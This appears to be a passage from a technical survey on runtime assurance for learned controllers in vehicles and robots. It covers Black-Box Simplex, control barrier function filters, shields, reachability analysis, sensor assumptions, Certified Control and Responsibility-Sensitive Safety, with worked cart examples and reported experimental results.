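The recovery controller for a cart is easy to verify because it only brakes. Nobody has a verified controller that can untangle fifteen fast aircraft on converging paths. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, allow the backup to be unverified too, and check its plans during operation. Each period has four steps:

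1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup produces a plan that starts with this command and then tries to bring the system to lasting safety.
3. The monitor simulates the plan, or calculates all the states it could lead to if the model includes uncertainty. If the plan is permanently safe, the monitor stores it in place of the old one.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan.

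If the new plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the system continues with the rest of the last plan that passed. For the cart, a plan might be "accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake until stationary", so the cart brakes if the next plan fails the check.

The proof is also by induction. The system starts with a permanently safe plan, and only another permanently safe plan can replace it. After the system carries out the first command of such a plan, the rest of the plan is still safe. So the system always has a safe plan, whatever the two controllers propose.

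A plan of finite length can keep a system safe permanently if it ends in a state the system can safely maintain. For example, a cart can stay parked. Aircraft can end in straight, level flight at constant speeds with every pair moving apart, because two aircraft separating on such courses will keep separating.

A monitor could satisfy the safety theorem by rejecting every new plan, so Mehmood and colleagues proved a second theorem. It shows that the main controller always keeps control if each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Few real backups could always find a safe plan when one exists, so experiments are needed to measure how much control the main controller keeps in practice.

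In the main experiment, simulated F-16s started at points around a circle and flew towards its centre. The backup used early ACAS Xu networks, designed for encounters between two aircraft. The table compares the results of using those networks alone with the results of using Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
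|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone caused much larger detours. With fifteen, the aircraft formed something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. In another test, twelve simulated ground robots crossed a circle. The monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times, and every robot reached its target without a collision.

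The F-16 results apply to a model without wind or sensor error. Mehmood and colleagues allowed for such errors with seven ground robots, whose motion is much simpler, and calculated all the reachable states in about two milliseconds. The F-16 model ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. At that rate, one computer simulating fifteen aircraft in turn would cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, though more processors would help. If a check is late, the stored plan takes over, so the delay is not dangerous, but the main controller loses control each time.

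### Handing control back and retraining

In early versions of Simplex, a main controller that proposed a dangerous action stayed disabled until somebody re-enabled it. A delivery robot that worked this way would spend much of its day waiting for help. But handing control back as soon as the state is safe can cause chattering, or rapid switching between the two controllers, because the main controller may immediately repeat its mistake.

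Phan and colleagues propose two ways to prevent this. The monitor can simulate the network and return control to it only if no new intervention would be needed for some time, or it can wait until the system is well away from the switching boundary. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, their rover needs 0.41 metres of clear space to remain recoverable. The monitor returns control to the network only when the rover has 0.81 metres.

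Neural Simplex also retrains the network while the recovery controller is in control. The network keeps proposing commands, which the system simulates but does not carry out. Training rewards good proposals and heavily penalises those that would have taken the system out of the safe set.

The rover had to reach a target among twelve fixed obstacles. In 10,000 simulated runs, the monitor intervened in 456, which provided about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues tested the network without its monitor from 1,000 starting positions. Before retraining, it gave an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it gave an unrecoverable command in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training improved the network less, probably because retraining concentrated on situations the rover had met. The rover still needs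 the monitor, because unrecoverable commands in 8 of 1,000 runs are far too many.

Their other main example was a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its recovery controller can only turn the pump off and cannot remove excess insulin, so the monitor has to reject an overdose before the pump delivers it. The researchers deliberately used a poorly trained network. The monitor intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600.

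A network trained behind a monitor may come to rely on it if training hides the network's mistakes. In a pendulum experiment, some networks learned only from the backup's command whenever it replaced an unrecoverable one. When these networks were tested without the monitor and backup, all 1,000 runs ended in an unrecoverable command. None did for networks whose training kept the unrecoverable commands as penalised examples.

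### The cost of a small safe set

A common objection to Simplex is that the verified safe set may be so small that the monitor interrupts the main controller long before there is any danger. The cart's rule adds only 1.41 metres to the stopping distance. But if the floor is sometimes wet and the brakes can then deliver only 2 metres per second squared, a rule that holds on every floor requires 27 metres at 10 metres per second, even when the floor is dry.

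Hobbs and colleagues agree that the safe set should be as large as possible. Its upper limit is the viability kernel, the set of all states from which some permitted control can keep the system out of harm forever. Outside the kernel, no controller can guarantee safety. The objection therefore concerns the gap between the kernel and the smaller safe set that engineers can verify.

Engineers can narrow the gap in several ways. If the cart's monitor decided every hundredth of a second, the required distance on a dry floor would fall from 11.41 to 10.14 metres. Checking plans during operation also helps, as the four-aircraft experiment showed. Some systems make a small change to an unsafe command instead of replacing the main controller.

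A system can also use several recovery controllers and choose a safe set that suits the current conditions. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, did this for a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. Before operation, they calculated safe sets for different ranges of path curvature, which took about 100 minutes for each recovery controller. During operation, the monitor uses only the sets that apply to the stretch of path ahead. This runtime calculation took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, in a control period of 50 milliseconds.

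Researchers combined a recovery controller that drives at 1 metre per second with one that drives at 1.5. The slower one has a larger safe set, and the faster one usually returns to the path sooner. In simulation, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds and measured how far the robot had strayed when the monitor intervened. The average was 0.41 metres with the slower recovery controller, 0.39 with the faster one and 0.44 with both. The combination therefore let the robot stray about a tenth farther before the monitor intervened. In all 4,000 runs, the robot stayed within its one-metre limit.

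These simulations used the same equations of motion as the safe sets, so predicting one period ahead was enough, as the theorem implies. The equations leave out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. On the real robot, predicting one period ahead failed badly, and Jäger and colleagues had to predict much further ahead. The table combines their results for three recovery set-ups on three circular tracks.

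| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Interventions | Violations of the one-metre limit | Largest deviation from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds (one period) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 metres |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.31 metres |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.11 metres |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.68 metres |

All three violations with a half-second look-ahead occurred with the combined recovery controllers, which had looked best in simulation. Because the researchers found an adequate look-ahead by experiment, the one-metre limit on the real robot is a test result and no longer follows from the theorem. Looking further ahead also makes the monitor intervene earlier, so the robot loses some of the room it gained from the larger safe sets.

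A neural network trained to imitate a human driver then drove the robot along an urban test track, while the monitor looked 0.6 seconds ahead. Over three runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres from the path. Excluding the start and end of each run, the monitor intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. A competent main controller evidently triggers the monitor so seldom that it loses little performance. However, three runs without a failure are weak evidence of safety, because they exclude, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 63% per run.

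Hobbs and colleagues intend run-time assurance to add to confidence in the main controller, not to replace it entirely. The main controller's quality also matters for performance, because a good monitor will override a poor controller much of the time.

### Learned controllers in flight

Learned controllers have flown under run-time limits for many years, usually with a human pilot as the last resort. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft, flown over two decades, whose neural network learns how the aircraft's real motion differs from the model used to design its controller. The network keeps learning in flight, and a safety pilot takes over if the aircraft behaves badly.

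The X-62A, a much faster example, is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it with safety pilots on board. Onboard software can disconnect the experimental controller if the aircraft breaches set flight limits. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used the aircraft to test controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards and penalties. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

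In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA reported that the safety pilots did not need to disengage the learned controller during the dogfights.

Engineers would have found it very hard to change the software this quickly if every version had needed a complete proof or a long statistical trial. The flights are good evidence that containment lets engineers test learned controllers in demanding conditions. They are weaker evidence for containment on an aircraft with nobody on board, because the X-62A's final backup was a trained pilot who could recognise dangers its designers had not listed.

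## Correcting unsafe commands

A switch discards the main controller's command even when a small change would have made it safe. A safety filter passes safe commands through and replaces each unsafe one with the nearest command that keeps the system in its safe set.

Take the cart at 10 metres per second with the crate 11.2 metres away. The switching rule requires 11.41 metres, so the recovery controller takes over and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. A filter instead works out which accelerations would still leave room to stop after the next tenth of a second. With an acceleration of a, the cart needs

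vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b) = 11 + 0.205a + 0.001a²

metres. This is no more than 11.2 as long as a is at most about 0.97. If the network requests 0.5, the filter does nothing, and if it requests 2, the filter reduces the command to 0.97. A switch that tests the proposed command would also allow 0.5, but it would respond to a request for 2 with full braking.

### A margin that cannot fall below zero

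Engineers often build filters from a control barrier function, a function h of the state that measures the safety margin. It has to meet three conditions:

- h is zero or more at every permitted starting state.
- h is negative at every harmful state.
- Wherever h is zero or more, some available command makes its rate of change, ḣ, at least −γh, where γ is a fixed positive number.

If the filter always chooses a command that meets the third condition, h never becomes negative. To see why, multiply h by e^(γt). The product changes at the rate e^(γt)(ḣ + γh), which is never negative, so the product never falls below its starting value. Therefore

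h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt) ≥ 0.

The margin can shrink towards zero but cannot cross it.

For the cart, h is the distance left over after an emergency stop, d − v²/(2b). Since d falls at the rate v and v rises at the rate a, ḣ = −v − va/b. The third condition becomes

a ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

When no margin is left, the condition permits only full braking, and it permits more commands as the margin grows. Full braking always satisfies the condition because it makes ḣ zero.

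The plain distance d would not work as a barrier function. It shrinks at the rate v whatever the command, so a cart moving fast near the crate has no command that meets the condition. According to *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), the main difficulty of the method is that a geometric limit doesn't guarantee that the vehicle has a command that can respect it.

When a vehicle has several commands, the filter finds the nearest permitted one by minimising the squared distance from the requested command, subject to the barrier condition and the limits of the motors. For many vehicles the condition is linear in the commands, so this is a small quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. For example, a drone might have to keep the sum of its forward and sideways accelerations at or below 2. If the network requests 3 forwards and 1 sideways, the nearest permitted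 command is 2 forwards and 0 sideways. Cutting only the forward acceleration, to 1, would also be safe but would be a larger change.

The derivation assumes that the filter can correct the command at every instant. With γ = 10 per second, the formula would let the cart in the example accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. But the motors hold each command for a tenth of a second, and by then the cart would have 6 millimetres less room than it needs to stop. Calculating over the whole tenth of a second gives the correct limit of 0.97 metres per second squared.

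### Computing a safe set backwards from harm

The cart's margin comes from a simple braking formula. For most vehicles nobody has such a formula, so engineers compute the safe set by reachability analysis. The tools that verify closed loops work forwards from the starting states with a fixed controller. To find a safe set, a program works backwards from the harmful states and considers every command:

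1. Give each state a score that is negative if the state is harmful, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the vehicle's radius.
2. For each command available in a state, find the lowest score that a disturbance such as wind could lead to next. Take the command for which this score is highest. If even that score is lower than the state's own, replace the state's score with it.
3. Repeat until the scores stop changing.

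The final score is the smallest margin the vehicle will ever have if it always responds as well as possible to the worst possible disturbances. States with a score of zero or more form the viability kernel. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) describes the continuous version, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, as a game between the control and the disturbance.

The usual program stores these scores on a grid. With 100 values for each variable, the cart's two variables need 10,000 scores. Five variables need ten billion, or about 40 gigabytes, and a drone with twelve would need 10²⁴. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five variables.

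A neural network can approximate the scores without a grid. Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced an early example, DeepReach, in 2021. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate results on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions. However, a learned score is an estimate, and a small error near the boundary can mark a state as safe when a crash is already unavoidable.

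### Shields for choices from a list

A shield filters decisions between a few options, such as whether to advance, wait or turn back. Engineers write its specification in temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015.

Suppose the cart must never run out of charge away from its charger. Let n be the number of aisle sections between the cart and the charger, and c the units of charge left. Each step uses one unit, whether the cart moves one section or waits. The specification is "always, if c is 0, then n is 0". A program constructs the shield by elimination:

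- It removes the states that break the rule, in which c is 0 and n is at least 1.
- It removes every state from which all choices lead to a removed state. With one unit left and two sections to go, for example, the cart will be stranded whatever it does.
- It repeats the second step until there is nothing more to remove. The states that remain are those in which c is at least n.

When the cart has three sections to go and four units left, the shield blocks it from moving farther away, because that would leave four sections to go and only three units. The cart can still wait or return.

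Some rules depend on past events. To enforce "after someone presses the button, stay out of the junction until they have crossed", the program records in each state whether somebody is waiting. Every such addition multiplies the number of states, so shields have the same scaling problem as grids. The guarantee also depends on the list of states being accurate. If a worn battery sometimes loses two units in a step, the cart can be stranded even though the shield works as designed.

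### When no command is permitted

A barrier filter fails if no available command meets its conditions. On a wet floor, the cart's brakes may deliver only 2 metres per second squared, while a barrier function calculated for a dry floor may require 5. Two conditions can also conflict, for example if the crate ahead requires the cart to brake at 3 or more and another cart close behind requires it to brake at 2 or less. Software often responds by relaxing the conditions as little as possible. This always produces a command, but one that is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

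In *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) simulated this problem with three aircraft flying in formation among 24 zones that weapons could reach. The aircraft could slow down by at most a fifth. When no permitted command met all of the barrier filter's conditions, the filter relaxed them and let aircraft enter the zones. The filter also pushed the lead aircraft off a path already known to be safe, because the path approached a zone faster than the barrier condition allowed.

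Their alternative, gatekeeper, checks whole trajectories:

1. The planner proposes a trajectory for the next few seconds.
2. For each of several switching times, gatekeeper follows the proposal up to that time and then adds a backup manoeuvre.
3. It simulates each combination. A combination passes if it avoids harm throughout and ends in a set of states where the backup controller can keep the vehicle indefinitely.
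4. The vehicle commits to the combination that passes and departs least from the proposal. If none passes, it continues with the last one it committed to.

As with Black-Box Simplex, the vehicle always has a checked plan, and the checks cover all the constraints together. In the formation flight, the backup manoeuvre was to join the leader's path. No aircraft entered a zone under gatekeeper, and the computation for the whole flight took 3.6 seconds. With a conventional trajectory optimiser, the computation took 303 seconds and aircraft still entered the zones. The simulation did not model collisions between the aircraft.

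Searching over switching times also reduces unnecessary interventions. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a side pocket where it could hide. An obstacle as wide as the hallway passed through repeatedly at twice the robot's top speed. They compared gatekeeper with model predictive shielding, which tests switching only at the next update, and with a barrier function calculated from the backup manoeuvre.

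| Method | Time the main controller kept command | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function from the backup manoeuvre | 28.8% | No |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes |

The first two methods kept sending the robot back to the pocket, while gatekeeper let it leave once a later retreat would be safe. But an immediate retreat may be unsafe during part of such a plan, so the robot has to continue as planned even if something unexpected happens. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that the longer a predicted manoeuvre lasts, the more sensitive the prediction can be to noise. A poor backup manoeuvre still makes any of these methods overcautious.

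### Training with a filter

Chattering affects filters as well as switches. A network that does not account for the filter may keep outputting unsafe commands, and the repeated corrections make the vehicle jerk. In the cart example, a tenth of a second of acceleration at 0.97 uses up the whole margin, and the filter must then brake fully. A smaller γ makes the change more gradual, but the filter also begins to intervene sooner. If it has to preserve at least half the margin in each period, it brakes at about 2 metres per second squared at first, then at 3.4 and 4.2.

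Another remedy is to train the network with the filter in place. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) used reinforcement learning to teach networks to fly a simulated quadrotor around a figure of eight. Their filter looked 20 steps ahead and made the smallest correction that left a safe plan available. They trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points, with a perfect flight scoring 250.

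| Training method | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| No filter, penalty for breaking limits | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| Filter, small penalty for corrections | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Filter, penalty ten times larger | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |

With the small penalty, the networks came to rely on the filter so much that they could hardly fly without it. The larger penalty kept the average score up, but all the networks still broke the limits when they flew without the filter. The larger penalty also halved the measured jerkiness compared with the smaller one.

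The filter made each training step about five times slower, but networks trained with it needed far fewer steps to learn. Its clearest benefit was safety during training, which matters most when a network learns on a real machine. It improved the final flying much less. On a real palm-sized drone, the best network trained with the filter scored 316 out of 375, while one trained without a filter, but with a penalty for breaking limits, scored 312.

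Agents don't always become dependent on run time assurance. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents on a pendulum task and two spacecraft-docking tasks, using both switches and barrier filters. The following results are for agents trained with one learning algorithm and a switch that simulated its backup controller.

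| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with switch | Success without switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Agents trained the same way sometimes differed only because of the random numbers used in training. Switches with a precomputed safe set produced the agents that performed best on their own. Hamilton and colleagues think this is because a switch intervenes only at the last moment, which leaves the agent more to explore, while a filter steers it away from the boundary earlier.

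They also tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning and found that many comparisons had favoured the new method, for instance by giving it easier starting positions. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. A developer should therefore test a network with and without its filter, from the same starting positions and over several training runs.

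### Filters on physical robots

Recent tests show that learned filters can work outside simulation. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a delivery robot whose filter learned only from synthetic warehouse data. With the filter, the robot drove at constant speed through all ten random arrangements of obstacles. The best planner without a filter completed seven. At 95% confidence, ten successes rule out only failure rates above 26%, and the researchers call the test a demonstration.

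The barrier value sometimes became slightly negative during these runs, meaning the robot had left its predicted safe set and the guarantee no longer applied. Extra clearance around the obstacles prevented a collision. The palm-sized drone's flights had a similar weakness. Its filter assumes a maximum error in the predicted motion. The researchers measured errors as large as 0.127 but set the maximum at 0.052 because the data contained many outliers, so the theorem doesn't cover the largest errors they measured.

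A filter can also work directly from a camera. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trained a network to imitate a barrier filter that had fuller information about the surroundings. It tested several main controllers on a wheeled robot in 180 episodes, some with the filter and some without. The filter reduced collisions and took 9.2 milliseconds per decision. In crowded areas it slowed the robot, which occasionally ran out of time.

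Avoiding harm at each moment may not be enough to finish a task safely. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) compares three filters for a four-legged robot jumping a 25-centimetre gap, over 1,000 simulated attempts with each. The robot rarely completed the jump with a filter that only avoided falls. With a second filter that also required it to reach the far side, it often got across but could fall on landing. The third filter also required the robot to remain safe after landing, and it succeeded much more often. The robot then made the jump on real hardware.

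### Who verifies the filter

The guarantee depends on the safe set, and the programs that compute safe sets are usually large, unverified and subject to rounding errors. In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) leave such a program unverified and check its output with KeYmaera X, the proof assistant used for VeriPhy. The output is a control envelope, which specifies the permitted commands for each state.

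Like the safety theorem for switches, their theorem reduces proving safety for all time to checking a single decision period. Every permitted command must keep the system harmless throughout the period and leave a permitted command available at the end.

To establish these facts, the pipeline first approximates the motion by a polynomial with a proven error bound. It uses the polynomial to calculate a shape that contains every state the system could reach, then has to show that this shape lies inside the permitted one. The shapes are zonotopes, which are made by sweeping a point along a list of directions in turn. General-purpose methods are too slow for the ten to twenty directions these shapes usually have, so a fast numerical solver finds a matrix that expresses one shape's directions in terms of the other's. KeYmaera X can check the matrix with simple exact arithmetic, and a small margin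 absorbs the solver's rounding errors.

Hellwig and colleagues applied the pipeline to a sliding mass and a model of a jet engine, each with two state variables. For both, they checked the final step, that one shape lies inside the other, by eye on a plot rather than with the formal proof their theorem could supply. The sliding mass was also supposed to withstand disturbances of up to 0.1 metres per second, but the proven error limit allows for only about a millionth of a metre per second. Neither example therefore fully proves the envelope under disturbance. Even with a full proof, the filter's own code would still need to be verified.

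Learned barrier functions are harder to check in advance. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) gives an example in which one satellite approaches another. A conventional verifier took 50 seconds to confirm a barrier network with two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds for one with four layers. It had not finished checking a network with eight layers of sixteen neurons after two hours.

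They propose checking, during operation, only the part of the network relevant to the satellite's current state. Every tenth of a second, a monitor calculates all the states the satellite could reach within a set time, given the limits of its thrusters. If any of them is harmful, the monitor finds the nearby boundary where the barrier value is zero and checks the barrier condition there. A ReLU network is linear within each pattern of on and off neurons, so each check involves only linear inequalities. If the condition fails, the monitor raises a warning and can trigger a backup.

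The checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when the monitor looked 20 seconds ahead. For a sixteen-layer network that the conventional verifier had found faulty, the monitor issued warnings in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A warning means the barrier condition fails somewhere the satellite could go, so many of these runs may have been harmless. If each warning triggered a backup controller, the backup would take over in more than half the runs with the 20-second look-ahead.

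Henzinger and colleagues proved that the monitor gives enough notice if every check finishes before the next observation. The average check takes 16 milliseconds, which is encouraging but doesn't show that every check finishes in time, because checks take longer near the boundary, where the satellite has the least time to spare.

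## What every guarantee assumes about the world

Proofs, statistical tests and safety filters all rely on a description of the world, such as an equation for how the cart brakes or a number for how far away the crate is. A theorem can show what follows from the description, but it can't show that the floor is dry or that the distance sensor works.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, define this gap precisely. An abstract guarantee is a property of a model and of whatever engineers prepared before operation, such as training data. An operational guarantee is a claim about a physical system in its actual surroundings, which an observation could prove false. Assumptions link the two:

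abstract guarantee and assumptions → operational guarantee

The abstract guarantee for the cart is that a point at distance d from the crate, moving at speed v, never reaches the crate if it obeys the switching rule. The operational guarantee is that this cart doesn't hit this crate. The assumptions include that the brakes deliver 5 metres per second squared, that the reading of d is correct, and that the crate doesn't move. If the brakes are worn, the cart may still stop in time, but the theorem no longer gives any reason to expect it to.

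### What researchers assume

Li and colleagues examined 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024, of which 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about run-time assurance. They extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions, then labelled each assumption by subject. Some assumptions received several labels, so there were 637 labels in total.

| Kind of assumption | Share of labels | Example for the cart |
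|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The braking equation matches the real cart |
| External constraints | 19.0% | The crate does not move |
| Physical | 18.7% | The brakes deliver 5 metres per second squared |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | The distance reading is correct |

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, but perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than behind guarantees of performance or guarantees that a workable plan exists. Li and colleagues infer that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted. One exception is a 2021 controller by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay, whose safety guarantee requires that at most k of any m consecutive readings go missing, a condition an engineer can check against a log.

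The survey measures what researchers write down, which may differ from what engineers check in practice. Li and colleagues note that page limits may explain some omissions, and that they may have counted some assumptions about sensing under their broad label for modelling abstractions.

Proof and containment both depend on assumptions about the world. Even the proof of seL4 assumes that the hardware works. Containment removes the assumption that the main controller is correct, but keeps those about sensors and physics. It also adds the assumption that the monitor's predictions match the system's actual motion. When this assumption failed in tests by Jäger and colleagues, a delivery robot repeatedly broke its one-metre limit.

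### A sensor that reads two metres too far

The fourth premise of the argument for containment, that the container can detect danger in time, depends heavily on the sensor.

Braking at b reduces the square of the cart's speed by 2b for every metre travelled, so the cart needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. Suppose the sensor overstates the distance by e metres, and the network has used all the room that the switching rule allows. The recovery controller then starts braking with only v²/(2b) − e metres left. When the cart reaches the crate, the square of its speed is

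v² − 2b(v²/(2b) − e) = 2be.

With b = 5 and an error of 2 metres, the square of the impact speed is 20, so the cart hits the crate at √20, or about 4.5 metres per second. The original speed cancels out, so the impact speed is the same whether the cart was travelling at 5 or at 10 metres per second.

In the earlier example, the monitor left the network in control at 11.42 metres, and the cart stopped 6 millimetres from the crate. If the sensor reads 11.42 metres but the crate is really 9.42 metres away, the same commands end in a collision. The theorem is still true, but it applies only to a cart with a correct sensor.

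Even small errors matter, because impact speed grows with the square root of the error. An error of 10 centimetres still allows an impact at 1 metre per second. A delayed reading has the same effect as a wrong one. At 10 metres per second, a reading that is 0.2 seconds old overstates the distance by 2 metres.

If the engineer knows that the error never exceeds 2 metres, the monitor can require 13.41 metres instead of 11.41. Conformal prediction can supply a similar margin that holds with a stated probability. Neither margin helps if the camera's network doesn't recognise the crate, because the monitor then has no distance to correct.

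### What a monitor has to see

Simplex works well when the state is easy to measure, such as the angle of a pendulum. On a road, finding an obstacle is usually harder than braking for it. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, argue that a monitor for a car should have three properties that conflict with one another:

- It should be verifiable, which means small and simple enough to prove correct.
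- It should be tolerant, which means it intervenes only when there is real danger.
- It should be sensitive, which means it prevents collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions.

Snow shows how making a safety monitor more accurate can make it harder to verify. Many driverless cars carry lidar, a scanner that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A monitor that brakes whenever a few pulses return early will stop for snowflakes. One that brakes only when at least a tenth of them return early will miss a motorcycle that fills less than a tenth of the view. Telling snow from a motorcycle takes more complex software, which is harder to verify. If the monitor relies on a camera, it will probably need a neural network, which would make it as hard to verify as the main controller.

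Automatic emergency braking, which many ordinary cars have, is made less sensitive so that it rarely brakes without cause. As a result, it may brake too late to prevent a collision.

This argument rests on experience and does not rule out a monitor with all three properties. The conflict is also milder in some settings than in others. In a warehouse with no snow, a slow cart could stop for anything its scanner detects and lose only a little time, but on a motorway, stopping when nothing is there can cause a crash.

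*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extends the Simplex idea to perception, aiming for verifiable collision avoidance even when the main obstacle detector fails. Jackson and colleagues instead have the main controller supply the monitor with evidence.

### Evidence that a small checker can test

In Certified Control, the main controller must justify each action it proposes by sending the monitor a certificate, which contains the action and sensor readings that support it. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to send but cannot alter them. The controller may need sophisticated software to find good evidence, but the monitor only has to check it.

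The main example is a certificate that the lane ahead is clear. A laser pulse reflected from 30 metres away shows that nothing blocked its path up to that point. The controller removes the reflections it attributes to snow and sends a selection of the rest to the monitor to check.

- Every point is at least the stopping distance away.
- The points extend across the full width and height of the lane.
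- No gap between neighbouring points exceeds a set limit.

An obstacle larger than the gaps between these pulses would have blocked at least one of them, and that pulse would have returned from too short a distance. If the controller misclassifies a real obstacle as snow and discards its points, the evidence is incomplete and the monitor rejects the certificate.

The proof relies on the fact that if neighbouring points on a line are at most δ apart, any stretch longer than δ within their span contains at least one of them. Jackson and colleagues proved this by hand and used an automatic solver to confirm it for up to 99 points. They also proved by hand that the monitor's code meets its specification. The code has 32 lines, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries.

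However, Jackson and colleagues make a small error when they extend this fact from one line to a whole lane. The points form horizontal rows, and each point may lie slightly above or below its row's stated height. Suppose the rows are 10 centimetres apart and points may stray by 1 centimetre. Jackson and colleagues add these figures and conclude that any sufficiently wide obstacle taller than 11 centimetres will be detected. But if the points in one row stray upwards by the full centimetre and those in the row below stray downwards by the same amount, the gap is 12 centimetres, and an obstacle 11.5 centimetres tall fits inside it. The limit should count the stray distance twice. This is easy to correct, but neither the proof of the code nor the solver could have revealed it, because the error lies in the step from what the code checks to what safety requires.

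The researchers tested the monitor on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates when the path was clear. When they altered the controller to discard readings from plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, the monitor rejected the certificate. These tests show the design can work, but they don't provide an error rate. The lidar readings were not yet signed, and the monitor always assumed the car was moving at top speed because the car could not measure its speed accurately.

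A second monitor checks lane markings in camera images. It tests whether the proposed lines are parallel, correctly spaced and consistent with bright edges. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, it caught several errors in lane detection. It failed when other cars hid the lines or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, which Jackson and colleagues consider too slow for a production car. They have not formally verified this monitor.

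Certified Control still requires people to trust the sensors, brakes and monitor, but not the complex perception software. This makes it a good answer to the dilemma when physical evidence is available. However, the lidar monitor cannot tell a paper bag from a rock, and it may miss a pole thinner than the gaps in its scan. If a bug stops the controller from producing a valid certificate, the car brakes unnecessarily. Even when the lane is clear, someone may be about to step into it.

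### Following distances and fault

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot always avoid a collision, because the cars around it could swerve into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, therefore aim for a weaker guarantee that the car never causes an accident, provided that other road users behave within reasonable limits. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

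Its best-known rule sets the minimum distance behind another car:

d = vρ + ½Aρ² + (v + Aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Here v is the speed of the car behind, ρ is its response time, A is its maximum acceleration during that time, and b is the minimum braking it then applies. The car in front travels at speed w and brakes at no more than B. The first three terms are the cart's switching rule, with ρ in place of T. The last term is the distance the car in front covers while it stops. The cart's rule has no such term because the crate doesn't move.

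Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, A = 2, b = 6 and B = 8. The minimum distance is 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 56.25, or about 39 metres.

If the distance becomes unsafe, the car behind has ρ seconds to respond. It must then brake at b or more until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. By the definition of the safe distance, it cannot hit the car in front while it does this, and the same argument applies each time the distance becomes unsafe. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes how this fits Simplex, with the distance rule as the monitor and the braking response as the backup. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof in KeYmaera X that the rules for driving along a lane prevent collisions, and transfers the result to code for testing in simulation.

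RSS also avoids some of the conflicts that arise when several monitors require different manoeuvres. A car works out the highest acceleration the rules allow for each neighbour and uses the lowest. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up when someone approaches from behind, which could conflict with braking for the car in front.

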